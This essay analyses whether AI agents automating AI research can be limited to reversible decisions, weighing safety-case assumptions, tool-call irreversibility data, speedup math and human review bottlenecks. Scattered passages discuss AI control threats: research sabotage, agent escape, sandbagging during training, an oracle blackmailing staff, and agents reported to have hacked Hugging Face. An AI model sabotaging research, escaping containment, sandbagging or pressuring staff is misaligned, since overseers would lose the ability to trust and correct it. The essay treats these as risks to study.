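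Resetting the data centre stops bad actions from adding up across runs. An agent that pursued one plan over 30 runs could take about 150 bad actions, many more than the 20 it needed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without contact, because the same underlying system would be reasoning in each.

This arrangement would suit the experiments in the deception project well. An AI could try two hundred variants of the training method on small models and report which worked best. If the report was wrong, the developer would still have its old model and could run the experiments again. The safety case doesn't cover releasing the model or what staff do with the report.

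### What has to be true for the setting to be low-stakes

This argument depends heavily on the sealed data centre, which leaves the agent only two ways to affect the outside world, through its output or by escaping. In 2026, agents under test at more than one developer, including the OpenAI models that hacked the startup Hugging Face, reached outside systems, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A developer therefore must show that its isolation works before it can call the setting low-stakes.

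Several other assumptions matter as well:

- The agent must not be extremely superhuman. Otherwise it might find a way to sabotage the research in very few actions, or to manipulate its own training.
- The agent must not hold back in training. A system that never tries certain strategies gives training no chance to reward them, so a developer needs evidence that this isn't happening. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.
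- Judges must not make the same mistakes consistently. Random errors wash out over many debates, but training would teach the system to exploit a shared bias.
- A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

Debate may also handle some research judgements badly, because experienced researchers often sense which project is worth pursuing without being able to defend the choice step by step. A paper could mislead through emphasis without containing any false statement. Buhl and colleagues hope that debating the agent's individual actions would catch some of this, but accept that it might not catch everything.

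They don't claim to have proved that automated research is safe. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They identify three threats but work through only research sabotage. They leave the other two, malicious code in the output and the agent's escape, to similar arguments. The oracle would need its own safety case, since it could try to persuade or blackmail the staff who talk to it.

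Companies also use agents in much more open settings than this. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that as of August 2026 around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Agents that write most of a company's code can't work in a data centre that staff wipe after every task, because the company needs to keep the code. Even if the low-stakes argument is sound for research in a sealed data centre, it may have little bearing on how developers now automate research.

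### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take actions that can't be undone. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. A tool call is a request by an agent to use software, for example to run a program, edit a file or send a message. Claude classified each call and judged that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering.

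This is encouraging for the defenders, but the study has several limits. Anthropic could look only at single calls, not at the sequences they belonged to. Deleting a file is permanent if the agent deleted the backup an hour earlier, but the call may look the same as one where the backup still exists. The data cover only one provider's customers. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic checked its judgments against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept staff from reading the sampled calls. No outside group has checked the result. Some calls probably came from tests in which nothing real happened.

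The sampling method also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same file repeatedly. Those edits are easy to undo, so they lower the irreversible share.

A more serious problem is that people had already chosen what the agents could do. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. If a company lets an agent write a customer email but has an employee send it, the irreversible step never appears in the data. So the 0.8% covers only the work that people had delegated by early 2026, and the irreversible share of all work could be much higher.

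The tasks people delegate are also changing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and used download figures to estimate their use. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes tasks such as editing files. Downloads also don't show whether anyone ran the tools. But if agents spend more of their time changing things, an early-2026 estimate of the irreversible share may already be too low.

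Anthropic also studied how users supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong.

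The defenders would expect this where mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic also says that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test, compare and review it before release. But someone who approves everything automatically also approves the irreversible actions, and interrupting an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent. So the rise in auto-approval is evidence that people are willing to delegate, but only weak evidence about whether they delegate the right things.

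Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asking for approval or confirmation before acting only 11% of the time. A choice between two ways of writing a program is usually reversible, so Claude could make it under the reversible-only rule. This suggests that people could be much less involved in coding without giving up any irreversible decisions, though some users will still want to choose because they have to live with the result.

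### From single calls to whole runs

Even a small irreversible share adds up over a long task, by the formula that Shu and Wei apply to irreversible losses. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible and the calls were independent, the chance that a run of 100 calls contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 55%.

A defender and a critic can therefore both be right about the same data, since more than 99% of agent actions can be reversible even if most long runs include one that nobody can undo.

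Many real sessions are shorter. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop where scientific curators used Claude Code. The logs of 153 sessions contained 5,816 tool calls, about 38 per session. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 26% of sessions that long would include an irreversible action. An agent that made 500 calls would almost certainly take at least one.

Tool calls aren't independent, though. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), agents running on several models mostly read and explored early in a task, while commands and edits often made up 70% to 90% of calls in the last quarter. Irreversible actions probably cluster too. If they always came in groups of four, with the same overall share, only about 18% of 100-call runs would contain any.

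Different kinds of run may also have different rates. Suppose that half of all calls come from coding runs, where 0.1% are irreversible, and half from other work, where 1.5% are. The average is still 0.8%, but about 10% of 100-call coding runs would contain an irreversible action, compared with 78% of the others. An agent running experiments on a small model is probably more like the coding agent. However, if Claude missed half of the irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample, the true rate would be 1.6%, and the original calculation would put the share of runs with an irreversible action at 80%.

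The reversible-only rule is easier to work under when irreversible steps are bunched together, because an agent that leaves them all to the end needs to ask a person only once. Even at the full 0.8%, a run of 100 calls contains fewer than one irreversible call on average. The 55% is the share of runs that will need a person at some point, and it doesn't measure how long the person will take.

### Agent actions are not safety decisions

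Anthropic counted tool calls, but the dispute is about safety decisions. Some safety decisions involve no tool call, such as deciding that a result in the deception project is solid enough to build on. Others involve a single call that looks harmless, such as when an agent releases a model by changing a setting that anyone could change back.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests agents on customer-service and IT tasks. In one task, the agent must wait for a board's approval before it makes a change. The software can easily reverse the change, so a classification based on tools would count it as reversible. But if the agent acts without approval, changing the record back doesn't alter that fact, and the paper calls this damage "governance-irreversible". It distinguishes this from actions that the tools themselves can't undo, such as deletions and outgoing messages.

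Other 2026 work on agents defines reversibility in different ways. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the software running the agent can automatically restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot. *Revisable by Design* (2026) allows actions that an opposite action can cancel, and excludes the time and computing already spent because nobody can recover them. Excluding them is sensible for file edits, but they are the main loss when a training run that took months is undone.

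*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is the most useful source for classifying research work because it follows a piece of work from drafting to deployment. It rates drafting code as fully reversible, proposing a change to a shared codebase as reversible, merging the change as semi-reversible, and deploying it to production as irreversible. Most research happens near the drafting end, which supports those who defend the limit. But research that never leaves the drafting stage doesn't make any released model safer.

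The share also depends on the denominator. Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5% of the tools on their list in their strictest class, or 57% of the tools that do more than read information. Even the lower figure is about 27 times Anthropic's share of calls, because it counts every tool equally, however often agents use it. Their guard would have requested approval for 22% of calls in harmless runs, partly because it also required approval for actions that people could undo with some effort or expense.

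Later changes can interfere with undoing a code change, as they did with ordinary files. In another of their experiments, an agent saved a change in Git, which programmers use to keep every version of their code, and a contributor then saved another. The standard undo command removed the contributor's entry from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file survived on disk. At a company where thousands of agents edit the same code, somebody has almost always made a later change.

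### Evidence from AI research itself

There seems to be no published estimate of how much alignment research, or AI research generally, is reversible. The researchers best placed to produce one are still calling for basic data. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far companies have automated research and whether people can still oversee it. They say that existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not reflect real automation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

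Anthropic has released some of the most detailed figures. According to Raj, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its online monitor, which checks every action before the agent carries it out, had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. The low rate doesn't show that AI research is almost entirely reversible, because a monitor can allow an irreversible action that looks legitimate or block a reversible one that looks suspicious.

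Anthropic's index of research automation comes closer to the data needed to settle the dispute, because it rates research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. Staff could also rate those tasks by whether people could undo a mistake, and how much time and resources that would take. Until a developer does something like this, both sides are extrapolating from ordinary software work. The defenders have more data, which the critics have good reasons to distrust.

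### Counting decisions, hours and consequences

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about how much of the research is reversible, because there are different ways to measure it. The table gives invented figures for the deception project. To match Anthropic's 0.8%, it includes 500 decisions, of which people keep four: whether to approve the full training run, give the new model to the company's own staff and agents, offer it to customers, and publish its weights. The last column shows, out of a total of 100, how much worse the outcome would be if someone got that part of the work wrong.

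| Part of the project | Decisions | Working hours | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and running experiments | 350 | 1,100 | 10 |
| Preparing and monitoring the training run | 90 | 400 | 8 |
| Testing the model and writing the safety case | 56 | 300 | 12 |
| The four reserved decisions | 4 | 200 | 70 |
| Total | 500 | 2,000 | 100 |

In this project, limiting AI to reversible decisions lets it settle 99.2% of the decisions and do 90% of the work, measured by working time. But it controls only 30% of what could go wrong, measured by consequence.

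Counting decisions is the least informative measure, because the result depends on how finely one divides the work. If an agent chooses the settings for each of two hundred variants separately, the project gains hundreds of reversible decisions, but people control the same things as before. Anthropic's 0.8% figure has the same weakness, since an agent's work appears more reversible if it makes ten small edits instead of one large one.

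Working time is a better measure than a count of decisions of how much labour automation can save. It fits Carlsmith's view that safety depends on a huge amount of competent research. If that is right, a rule that lets AI do 90% of the work keeps most of the value of automation. Working time is also harder to manipulate, though it changes as agents get faster.

Consequence is closest to what the critics mean by value, and it varies most between projects. If the developer were making a small update to a model already on the market and never meant to publish the weights, the reserved decisions might account for 20 points instead of 70. If it were about to publish the first open-weight model that could help someone build a biological weapon, they might account for 99. The hours would hardly change in either case. The split also assumes that each loss has one source, but a bad test result that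 enters the safety case can also make the release decision wrong.

But by keeping a decision with people, the rule gives up only what AI would gain by deciding better than they do, not everything that a wrong decision could lose. If staff would get the reserved decisions right 90% of the time and AI 95%, keeping them with staff loses an average of 5% of 70, or 3.5 points. The rule gives up a large share of the benefit only if AI would judge these decisions much better than people do. At present a developer would have trouble showing that, since it makes few such decisions and may not find out for years whether they were right.

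None of the three measures shows how long the project takes. Agents can do much of the other 1,800 hours of work in parallel, so the 10% of working hours that people keep could easily take up most of the project's duration.

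## How much speedup remains when people keep the irreversible decisions

Critics who say that people will set the pace are talking about elapsed time, the days from a project's start to its end. Ten people can share a hundred hours of testing and finish in a day or two, but a release decision has to wait until the testing is over. The reserved share, h, is the fraction of a project's elapsed time that decisions reserved for people take up before AI speeds anything up.

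### Amdahl's law

Suppose that the deception project takes people 100 days, and that 5 of those days go to reserved decisions such as approving the full training run and the release. AI then does the other 95 days of work 50 times faster, in 1.9 days. The project now takes 6.9 days, which is about 14.5 times faster. The reserved decisions take up 72% of the new schedule, up from 5%.

The same reasoning works for any project. If the original time is 1, people still need h for the reserved decisions, and AI, working s times faster, needs (1 − h)/s for the rest. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

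speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the idea to the company's own work and reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. The table shows the speedup for three different shares reserved for people.

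| Reserved share (h) | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit as AI gets faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 100 | None |
| 2% | 8.5 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

If people keep a share h of the work, the project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/h, no matter how fast AI becomes. When h is 20%, raising AI from 50 to 100 times human speed barely speeds up the project. When h is 2%, the same improvement makes the project a third faster.

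To test the critics' claim that the rule gives up most of the speedup, compare each result with s, the speedup if AI made the reserved decisions as well. The rule costs more than half when the project takes more than twice as long as it would without the rule:

h + (1 − h)/s > 2/s

Multiplying both sides by s and rearranging gives

h > 1/(s − 1).

Reserving decisions for people halves the speedup when those decisions add as much time as the whole project would have taken without the rule. The reserved share at which this happens is 33% when AI is 4 times faster, 11% at 10 times, 2% at 50 times and 1% at 100 times. If AI only doubles the pace, the share is 100%, so the rule can never remove more than half the speedup.

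The objection therefore gets stronger as AI gets faster. With a reserved share of 5%, the developer keeps 87% of the possible speedup when AI is 4 times faster, 69% at 10 times and 29% at 50 times. The developer still works faster with each improvement in AI, but falls further behind the speed it could reach without the rule.

A defender of the rule can point to the time still saved on the same project. With AI 50 times faster, the project takes 6.9 days under the rule instead of 2, but that saves 93.1 of the 98 days that AI could have saved, or 95%. The rule keeps a fraction 1 − h of the time saved, however fast AI is.

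Both calculations are correct, and which is more useful depends on what the developer needs. If it needs one safety fix before a deadline, the rule delays the fix by 4.9 days. If it runs one project after another, the speedup matters more, because in 100 days it could finish about 14 projects with the rule and 50 without it. Carlsmith's worry that safety research will fall behind capability research concerns a long series of projects, so the critics' measure fits it better.

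### Preparation that AI can speed up

Much of the time that people spend on a reserved decision goes into preparing for it. Before approving a release, staff collect test results, rerun doubtful tests and draft the safety case. Suppose that this takes four of the five reserved days, and that AI can do it 50 times faster as well. Then people keep only the one day in which they read the evidence and decide, and the speedup is

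1 / (0.01 + 0.99/50) ≈ 34.

Without changing who decides, the developer goes from keeping 29% of the possible speedup to keeping 67%.

This assumes that AI's preparation shortens the human part. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It combined a survey of developers with interviews, and tested whether developers who used AI for review had less difficulty handling the volume of code. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. They can't settle whether it helps, because the interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review when they already have too much to read.

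The human part could also take longer. Researchers who ran the experiments themselves already know which results looked odd, but if agents ran two hundred experiments over a weekend, staff may have to learn this from scratch. If the reserved decisions then took ten days, the project would take 11.9 days, and the speedup would fall from 14.5 to 8.4.

A developer can save that time by letting staff decide from an AI summary, but the less the staff check, the closer they come to deferring to the AI.

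### Time that nobody can shorten

The comparison with s also assumes that AI could speed up the entire project if people let it, but some steps take a fixed time whoever is in charge. If computing takes 20 of the project's 100 days and nobody can shorten it, the project takes 20 + 80/50 = 21.6 days even without the rule, a speedup of about 4.6. If people also keep five days of decisions, it takes 20 + 5 + 75/50 = 26.5 days, a speedup of about 3.8.

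Here the rule loses 18% of the possible speedup, compared with 71% when computing takes no time. The reserved share would have to reach about 22%, instead of 2%, before the rule lost half the speedup, because the reserved decisions would have to take as long as the rest of the work, which now takes much longer.

It's unclear how much of the time AI research takes depends on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other training. This shows that experiments need a lot of computing, but not how long researchers wait for them. The paper also reports that attempts to measure whether extra labour can replace computing in AI research have been inconclusive. If it can't, faster agents will mostly wait for chips, and leaving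 irreversible decisions to people will slow research little.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects that computing may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. But AI can also reduce the computing an experiment needs. Anthropic tests each Claude model by having it speed up the training code for a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training runs, which start from much better code.

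A limited release that has to run for 30 days to reveal a rare fault takes 30 days whether people or AI make the decision, so those days shouldn't count toward the share reserved for people. Keeping irreversible decisions with people adds only the time they need beyond what AI would need to make the same decisions equally well.

Some work may also stay with people because AI isn't good enough at it yet. Anthropic describes choosing research directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Such choices are usually reversible, so the rule would allow AI to make them, but a developer that distrusts AI's judgment would keep them with people anyway. If they take 9% of the time and AI is 50 times faster on everything else, the speedup without the rule is 9.2. If the rule reserves decisions that take another 5% of the time, the speedup falls to 6.4, a loss of about 31%.

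That protection will disappear if AI gets better at choosing directions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a poor path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Selecting moments where the researcher had chosen poorly favoured the models. In 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won about 20% of the time.

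### Overlapping work and parallel projects

Staff can often start on a reserved decision before the previous step ends, which Amdahl's law in its simple form doesn't allow for. For example, they can read the test plan and the draft safety case during the 20-day training run. If three of the five reserved days overlap with the run, the project takes 23.5 days instead of 26.5, and the speedup is 4.3 instead of 3.8. The last two days must come after the run because they depend on how the trained model behaves.

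Agents can also work on other projects while one waits for approval. In the example with no fixed computing time, a single project takes 6.9 days, and the agents are idle for five of them. If the agents start the next project during the wait, the people making the decisions stay busy, and the developer finishes a project every five days. That is 20 times the original rate, compared with 14.5 times when the developer runs one project at a time.

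A second team of decision-makers would raise the rate to 40 times. Automation frees researchers who could join such a team, although a company may want the same few senior people to make every release decision. Extra teams don't shorten any single project, so they help most when a developer has many independent questions to study and least when each project depends on the result of the last, as with successive generations of a model.

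OpenAI has some evidence that a developer can shift computing to other work when it restricts one project. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing that staff allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The figures don't show whether the substitute work was worth as much as the Astra work. If a developer moves its agents to less important projects while the main one waits, the main project is still delayed.

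### Meetings and queues

Waiting for a reserved decision can take much longer than making it. Suppose each of the deception project's four reserved decisions waits for a weekly meeting. The average wait is 3.5 days, so the four waits take 14 of the original 100 days, even if the meetings take almost no time. With AI 50 times faster on the rest, the project takes 15.7 days and the speedup is 6.4. If the same people took each decision within a day of receiving the evidence, the project would take 5.7 days and the speedup would be 17.5.

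Weekly meetings let people consider several related decisions together without relearning the background each time. This schedule made sense when a project took months and a few days' wait hardly mattered. Once the AI work takes two days, waiting for meetings becomes the longest part of the project.

Staff can also approve a whole plan in advance. For instance, they could approve ten training runs at once, subject to a spending limit and a list of measurement results that would automatically stop a run. That works as long as ordinary software can check the conditions. If an AI has to judge whether a run still fits the plan, the developer has handed part of the decision to the AI.

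Queues cause a different problem, because they make the reserved share grow. If decisions arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average time from arrival to completion is

time to make one decision / (1 − u),

where u is the fraction of the decision-makers' time that the decisions fill. With one day per decision, a team that is busy 50% of the time takes two days on average, including the wait. At 80% it takes five days, and at 90% it takes ten.

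Suppose the team is busy 45% of the time and AI then doubles the number of projects. The average time per decision, including waiting, rises from 1.8 days to 10, although each decision still needs only one day of work. A critic who measured the share of work reserved for people before automation would therefore understate how much the rule slows the work. Keeping some decision-makers free most of the time would reduce the delay, and it costs little compared with the agents and computing that would otherwise sit idle.

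### Human review at software companies

Software companies already face a version of this problem, since AI produces code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a codebase that colleagues usually review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

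Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to be accepted than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

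A 20% delay is much smaller than the queue formula would give for a doubled load, probably mainly because the company had people review fewer of the changes. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also did less on the changes they still saw. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

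The study is better evidence against having people check everything than against reserving a few irreversible decisions for them, though critics of the reversible-only rule can cite it as proof that human review becomes the bottleneck. Most of the decisions in the study were about accepting code into a shared codebase. People can usually reverse these with some work, so the rule would let AI make many of them.

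The company's experience supports part of the defenders' case, because the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as AI took over reviewing. He et al. warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on spending for AI tools, and the company itself decided which changes to label as AI-written. The data do not show whether the changes that lost human review were the easiest to undo.

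The growth in approvals without comment is more worrying for the rule. If the same thing happened to release decisions, the developer would stay fast because people had stopped examining the evidence, but its records would still show that a person approved every release.

Reviewers of public AI research code seem to be giving it less attention as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people wrote about half as many review comments per thousand lines in open-source AI research projects as they had in early 2024. They reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor appropriately, so prolific contributors may explain the gap better than AI use does.

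The extra review work per change seems modest, though studies disagree about it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found longer reviews but no more rounds. Either way, the volume of code matters far more than the difficulty of reviewing each change.

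### From code to releases

If human stages limit a process, the gains from AI should shrink as work gets closer to the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, adopters' lines of code rose to 17.3 times the comparison level, saved changes to 2.8 times, the number of projects they worked on to 1.5 times, and releases to 1.3 times.

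The economists also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. When AI's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 0.25% more of it relative to that effort. With so little substitution, even unlimited automation of the early stages would increase releases by only a limited amount.

As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if AI made part of the process 2.8 times faster and the release rate rose to only 1.3 times its earlier level, about 64% of the original time went to work that AI didn't speed up. That share is far above any threshold in the critics' argument about AI that is at least 10 times faster.

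But the 64% includes deciding what to build, fixing bugs, and coordinating with colleagues, so it isn't the share of work that would be reserved for people because it is irreversible. Some developers may also not have wanted to release more often, and most app releases are fairly easy to correct with an update. The finding shows that people's work holds back final output, but not that irreversible decisions are the reason.

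More releases don't necessarily create more value either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across major app marketplaces but no increase in total app use in the first three months. This may be partly because some new apps are poor and partly because users need time to discover them. A safety project could similarly produce a hundred new training methods that nobody has the time or confidence to use in a released model.

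### What AI developers have measured

The studies of software companies cover ordinary code. OpenAI and Anthropic report on AI research, but neither has published how long people take to make the decisions reserved for them.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Its researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the available computing power had also grown. People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

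Interventions usually correct a misunderstanding or suggest a better approach, and the reversible-only rule requires neither. If agents need so much help that AI makes the rest of the work only 4 times faster, reserving 5% of the work for people reduces the possible speedup by just 13%. OpenAI also reports that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", which covers most of the reserved decisions in the deception project. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time, but gives no figures for these decisions.

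Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Such estimates deserve caution. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on productivity. Even an accurate answer would describe what employees produce on their own projects. That output could rise fourfold while the time from the start of a model's development to its release stayed the same.

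If we take the fourfold gain at face value, the threshold would be a third of the original time. Reserved decisions could hardly take that long in most research projects, although they might in a release that needs many approvals. So the critics' premise about pace is weak at the speeds developers now report, and a stronger case depends on a forecast that AI will soon be tens of times faster.

Anthropic's index of research automation, in which Claude leads 26% of the work, also fits the view that AI has not yet transformed the overall pace. If that work had taken 26% of the elapsed time, and Claude had finished it instantly while the rest took as long as before, the speedup would have been 1/0.74, or about 1.35. AI has to remove half of the elapsed time to double the pace. The actual speedup could be higher than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. The index measures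 shares of work, so it could rise to 90% while staff took as long as ever to approve a release.

A developer could use its own records to measure the share of project time taken up by decisions reserved for people. It would add up the time between the evidence being ready and people deciding, leaving out any delay that overlapped with other work, and divide the total by the length of the project. To learn how much the rule slows the project, it would also need to estimate how long a careful AI would have taken to review the same evidence.

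### Reserved decisions and compounding gains

Faster research also produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research again. If this feedback is strong enough, a small delay in each cycle could slow a developer far more than Amdahl's law suggests for a single project.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least about 15%. The index combines the results of many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI added nothing to productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had raised it fourfold by Opus 4.8, the gain Anthropic staff reported, then productivity rose by an average of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%, per point.

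That is below the threshold, and the fourfold gain is probably too high. But the economists stress that their calculation is rough and relies partly on 2024 estimates. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the feedback may become strong enough later.

Their model includes shortages of human labour as a possible bottleneck but doesn't deal with reserved decisions specifically. Amdahl's law shows how such decisions would weaken the feedback. Suppose AI is already 50 times faster and a developer wants to raise its overall pace by another 15%. Without reserved decisions, AI would have to become 57.5 times faster. With a reserved share of 5%, it would have to become 95 times faster, because its part of the project takes so little of the remaining time.

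For a critic, this is a serious drawback, because a developer that gives up the compounding gain loses more with every generation. Someone who fears rapid acceleration could see the same loss as a reason to adopt the rule. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The rule would slow both capability and safety research if it applied to both.

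*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a related effect, the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. That delay includes the time a company takes to approve a new model for its researchers to use. If staff take ten days to approve a model that took 100 days to build, approval makes up about 9% of the cycle. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the same approval makes up a third.

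The developer could shorten the delay by letting researchers use the new model in a sealed environment while staff decide whether to give it wider access. During its pause after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let some training workloads resume under stronger controls and kept others stopped. How much time a sealed environment saves depends on how useful the model is without wider access.

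## Whether AI advice can replace AI decisions

Under the reversible-only rule, AI can still advise people on the decisions it isn't allowed to make. Critics of the rule object to the delay, but they also argue that much of the value of automation lies in making the consequential decisions, so keeping those with people wastes AI's judgment where it matters most. If people get AI's advice, the only losses are the time they take to decide and whatever AI would still decide better than people who have its help.

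### Four ways to decide on a release

Suppose the deception project has reached its last stage, and someone has to decide whether to offer the new model to customers. The developer could arrange the decision in four ways.

| Arrangement | How the release decision works | Value kept | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide alone | Staff read the test results and make up their own minds | AI's experiments and tests | AI's judgment, and some speed |
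| AI recommends and people decide | AI argues for or against release, and staff approve or refuse | Experiments, tests, and as much of AI's judgment as staff can use well | Some speed |
| AI decides within limits | Staff set conditions beforehand, such as a minimum test score and a cap of 1,000 users, and AI releases or withdraws the model within them | Speed and AI's judgment in the cases that staff foresaw | Both, in all other cases |
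| AI decides | AI releases the model when it judges the model safe enough | All the speed and all of AI's judgment | People's chance to stop a mistake |

AI can run the experiments and tests whether it makes the decisions, advises on them, or leaves them entirely to people. If safety depends on a huge amount of competent research, as Carlsmith describes, automation keeps most of its value even when people decide without AI advice.

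For an API release whose harms would be slow, the reversible-only rule roughly allows AI to decide within limits. AI could start a small trial and withdraw the model if complaints rose, while staff would still decide whether to publish the weights. But the limits depend on good measurements. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so an AI whose limits were based on OpenAI's tests could have released the same model.

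Letting AI decide can also be temporary. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might later hand decisions back, and that people should therefore keep their own decision-making institutions running. For example, a developer that had disbanded its release committee would find it hard to take back decisions about releases.

The usual argument for letting AI decide is that it would decide better. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument for handing decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophical questions, on the grounds that they would be more likely than people to get important moral questions right and less likely to make terrible moral mistakes. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives a reason for caution even about an AI that never lies or disobeys. It compares such an AI to a candidate for chief executive of a nonprofit. The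 board may trust the candidate completely and still be wrong to hire someone whose values or attitude to risk differ from its own.

The new model's honesty is mostly a question of fact, and AI may come to judge it better than staff can. How much risk customers should bear is partly a question of values. If AI only makes recommendations, it can estimate the risk while people decide whether to accept it.

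### How people use AI advice

Advice preserves AI's value only if people can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. It also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that AI help improved people's performance but that explaining the advice added nothing. People therefore usually do better with AI advice than without it, but often not as well as the better of the two would do alone.

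In one experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one from photographs and one from technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others saw both assessments as well. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was correct.

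People followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, but seeing them disagree didn't change what people did. Written explanations improved accuracy, apparently also by making people follow the advice more, which helps when the advice is usually right. The participants' response to agreement was reasonable, since agreement between separate sources is often good evidence outside the experiment. But staff may be reassured in the same way when they read that a model did well on both an honesty test and an inspection of its internal workings, even if both checks share a fault.

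Bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant while they answered reasoning puzzles. Accurate advice improved their results, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers.

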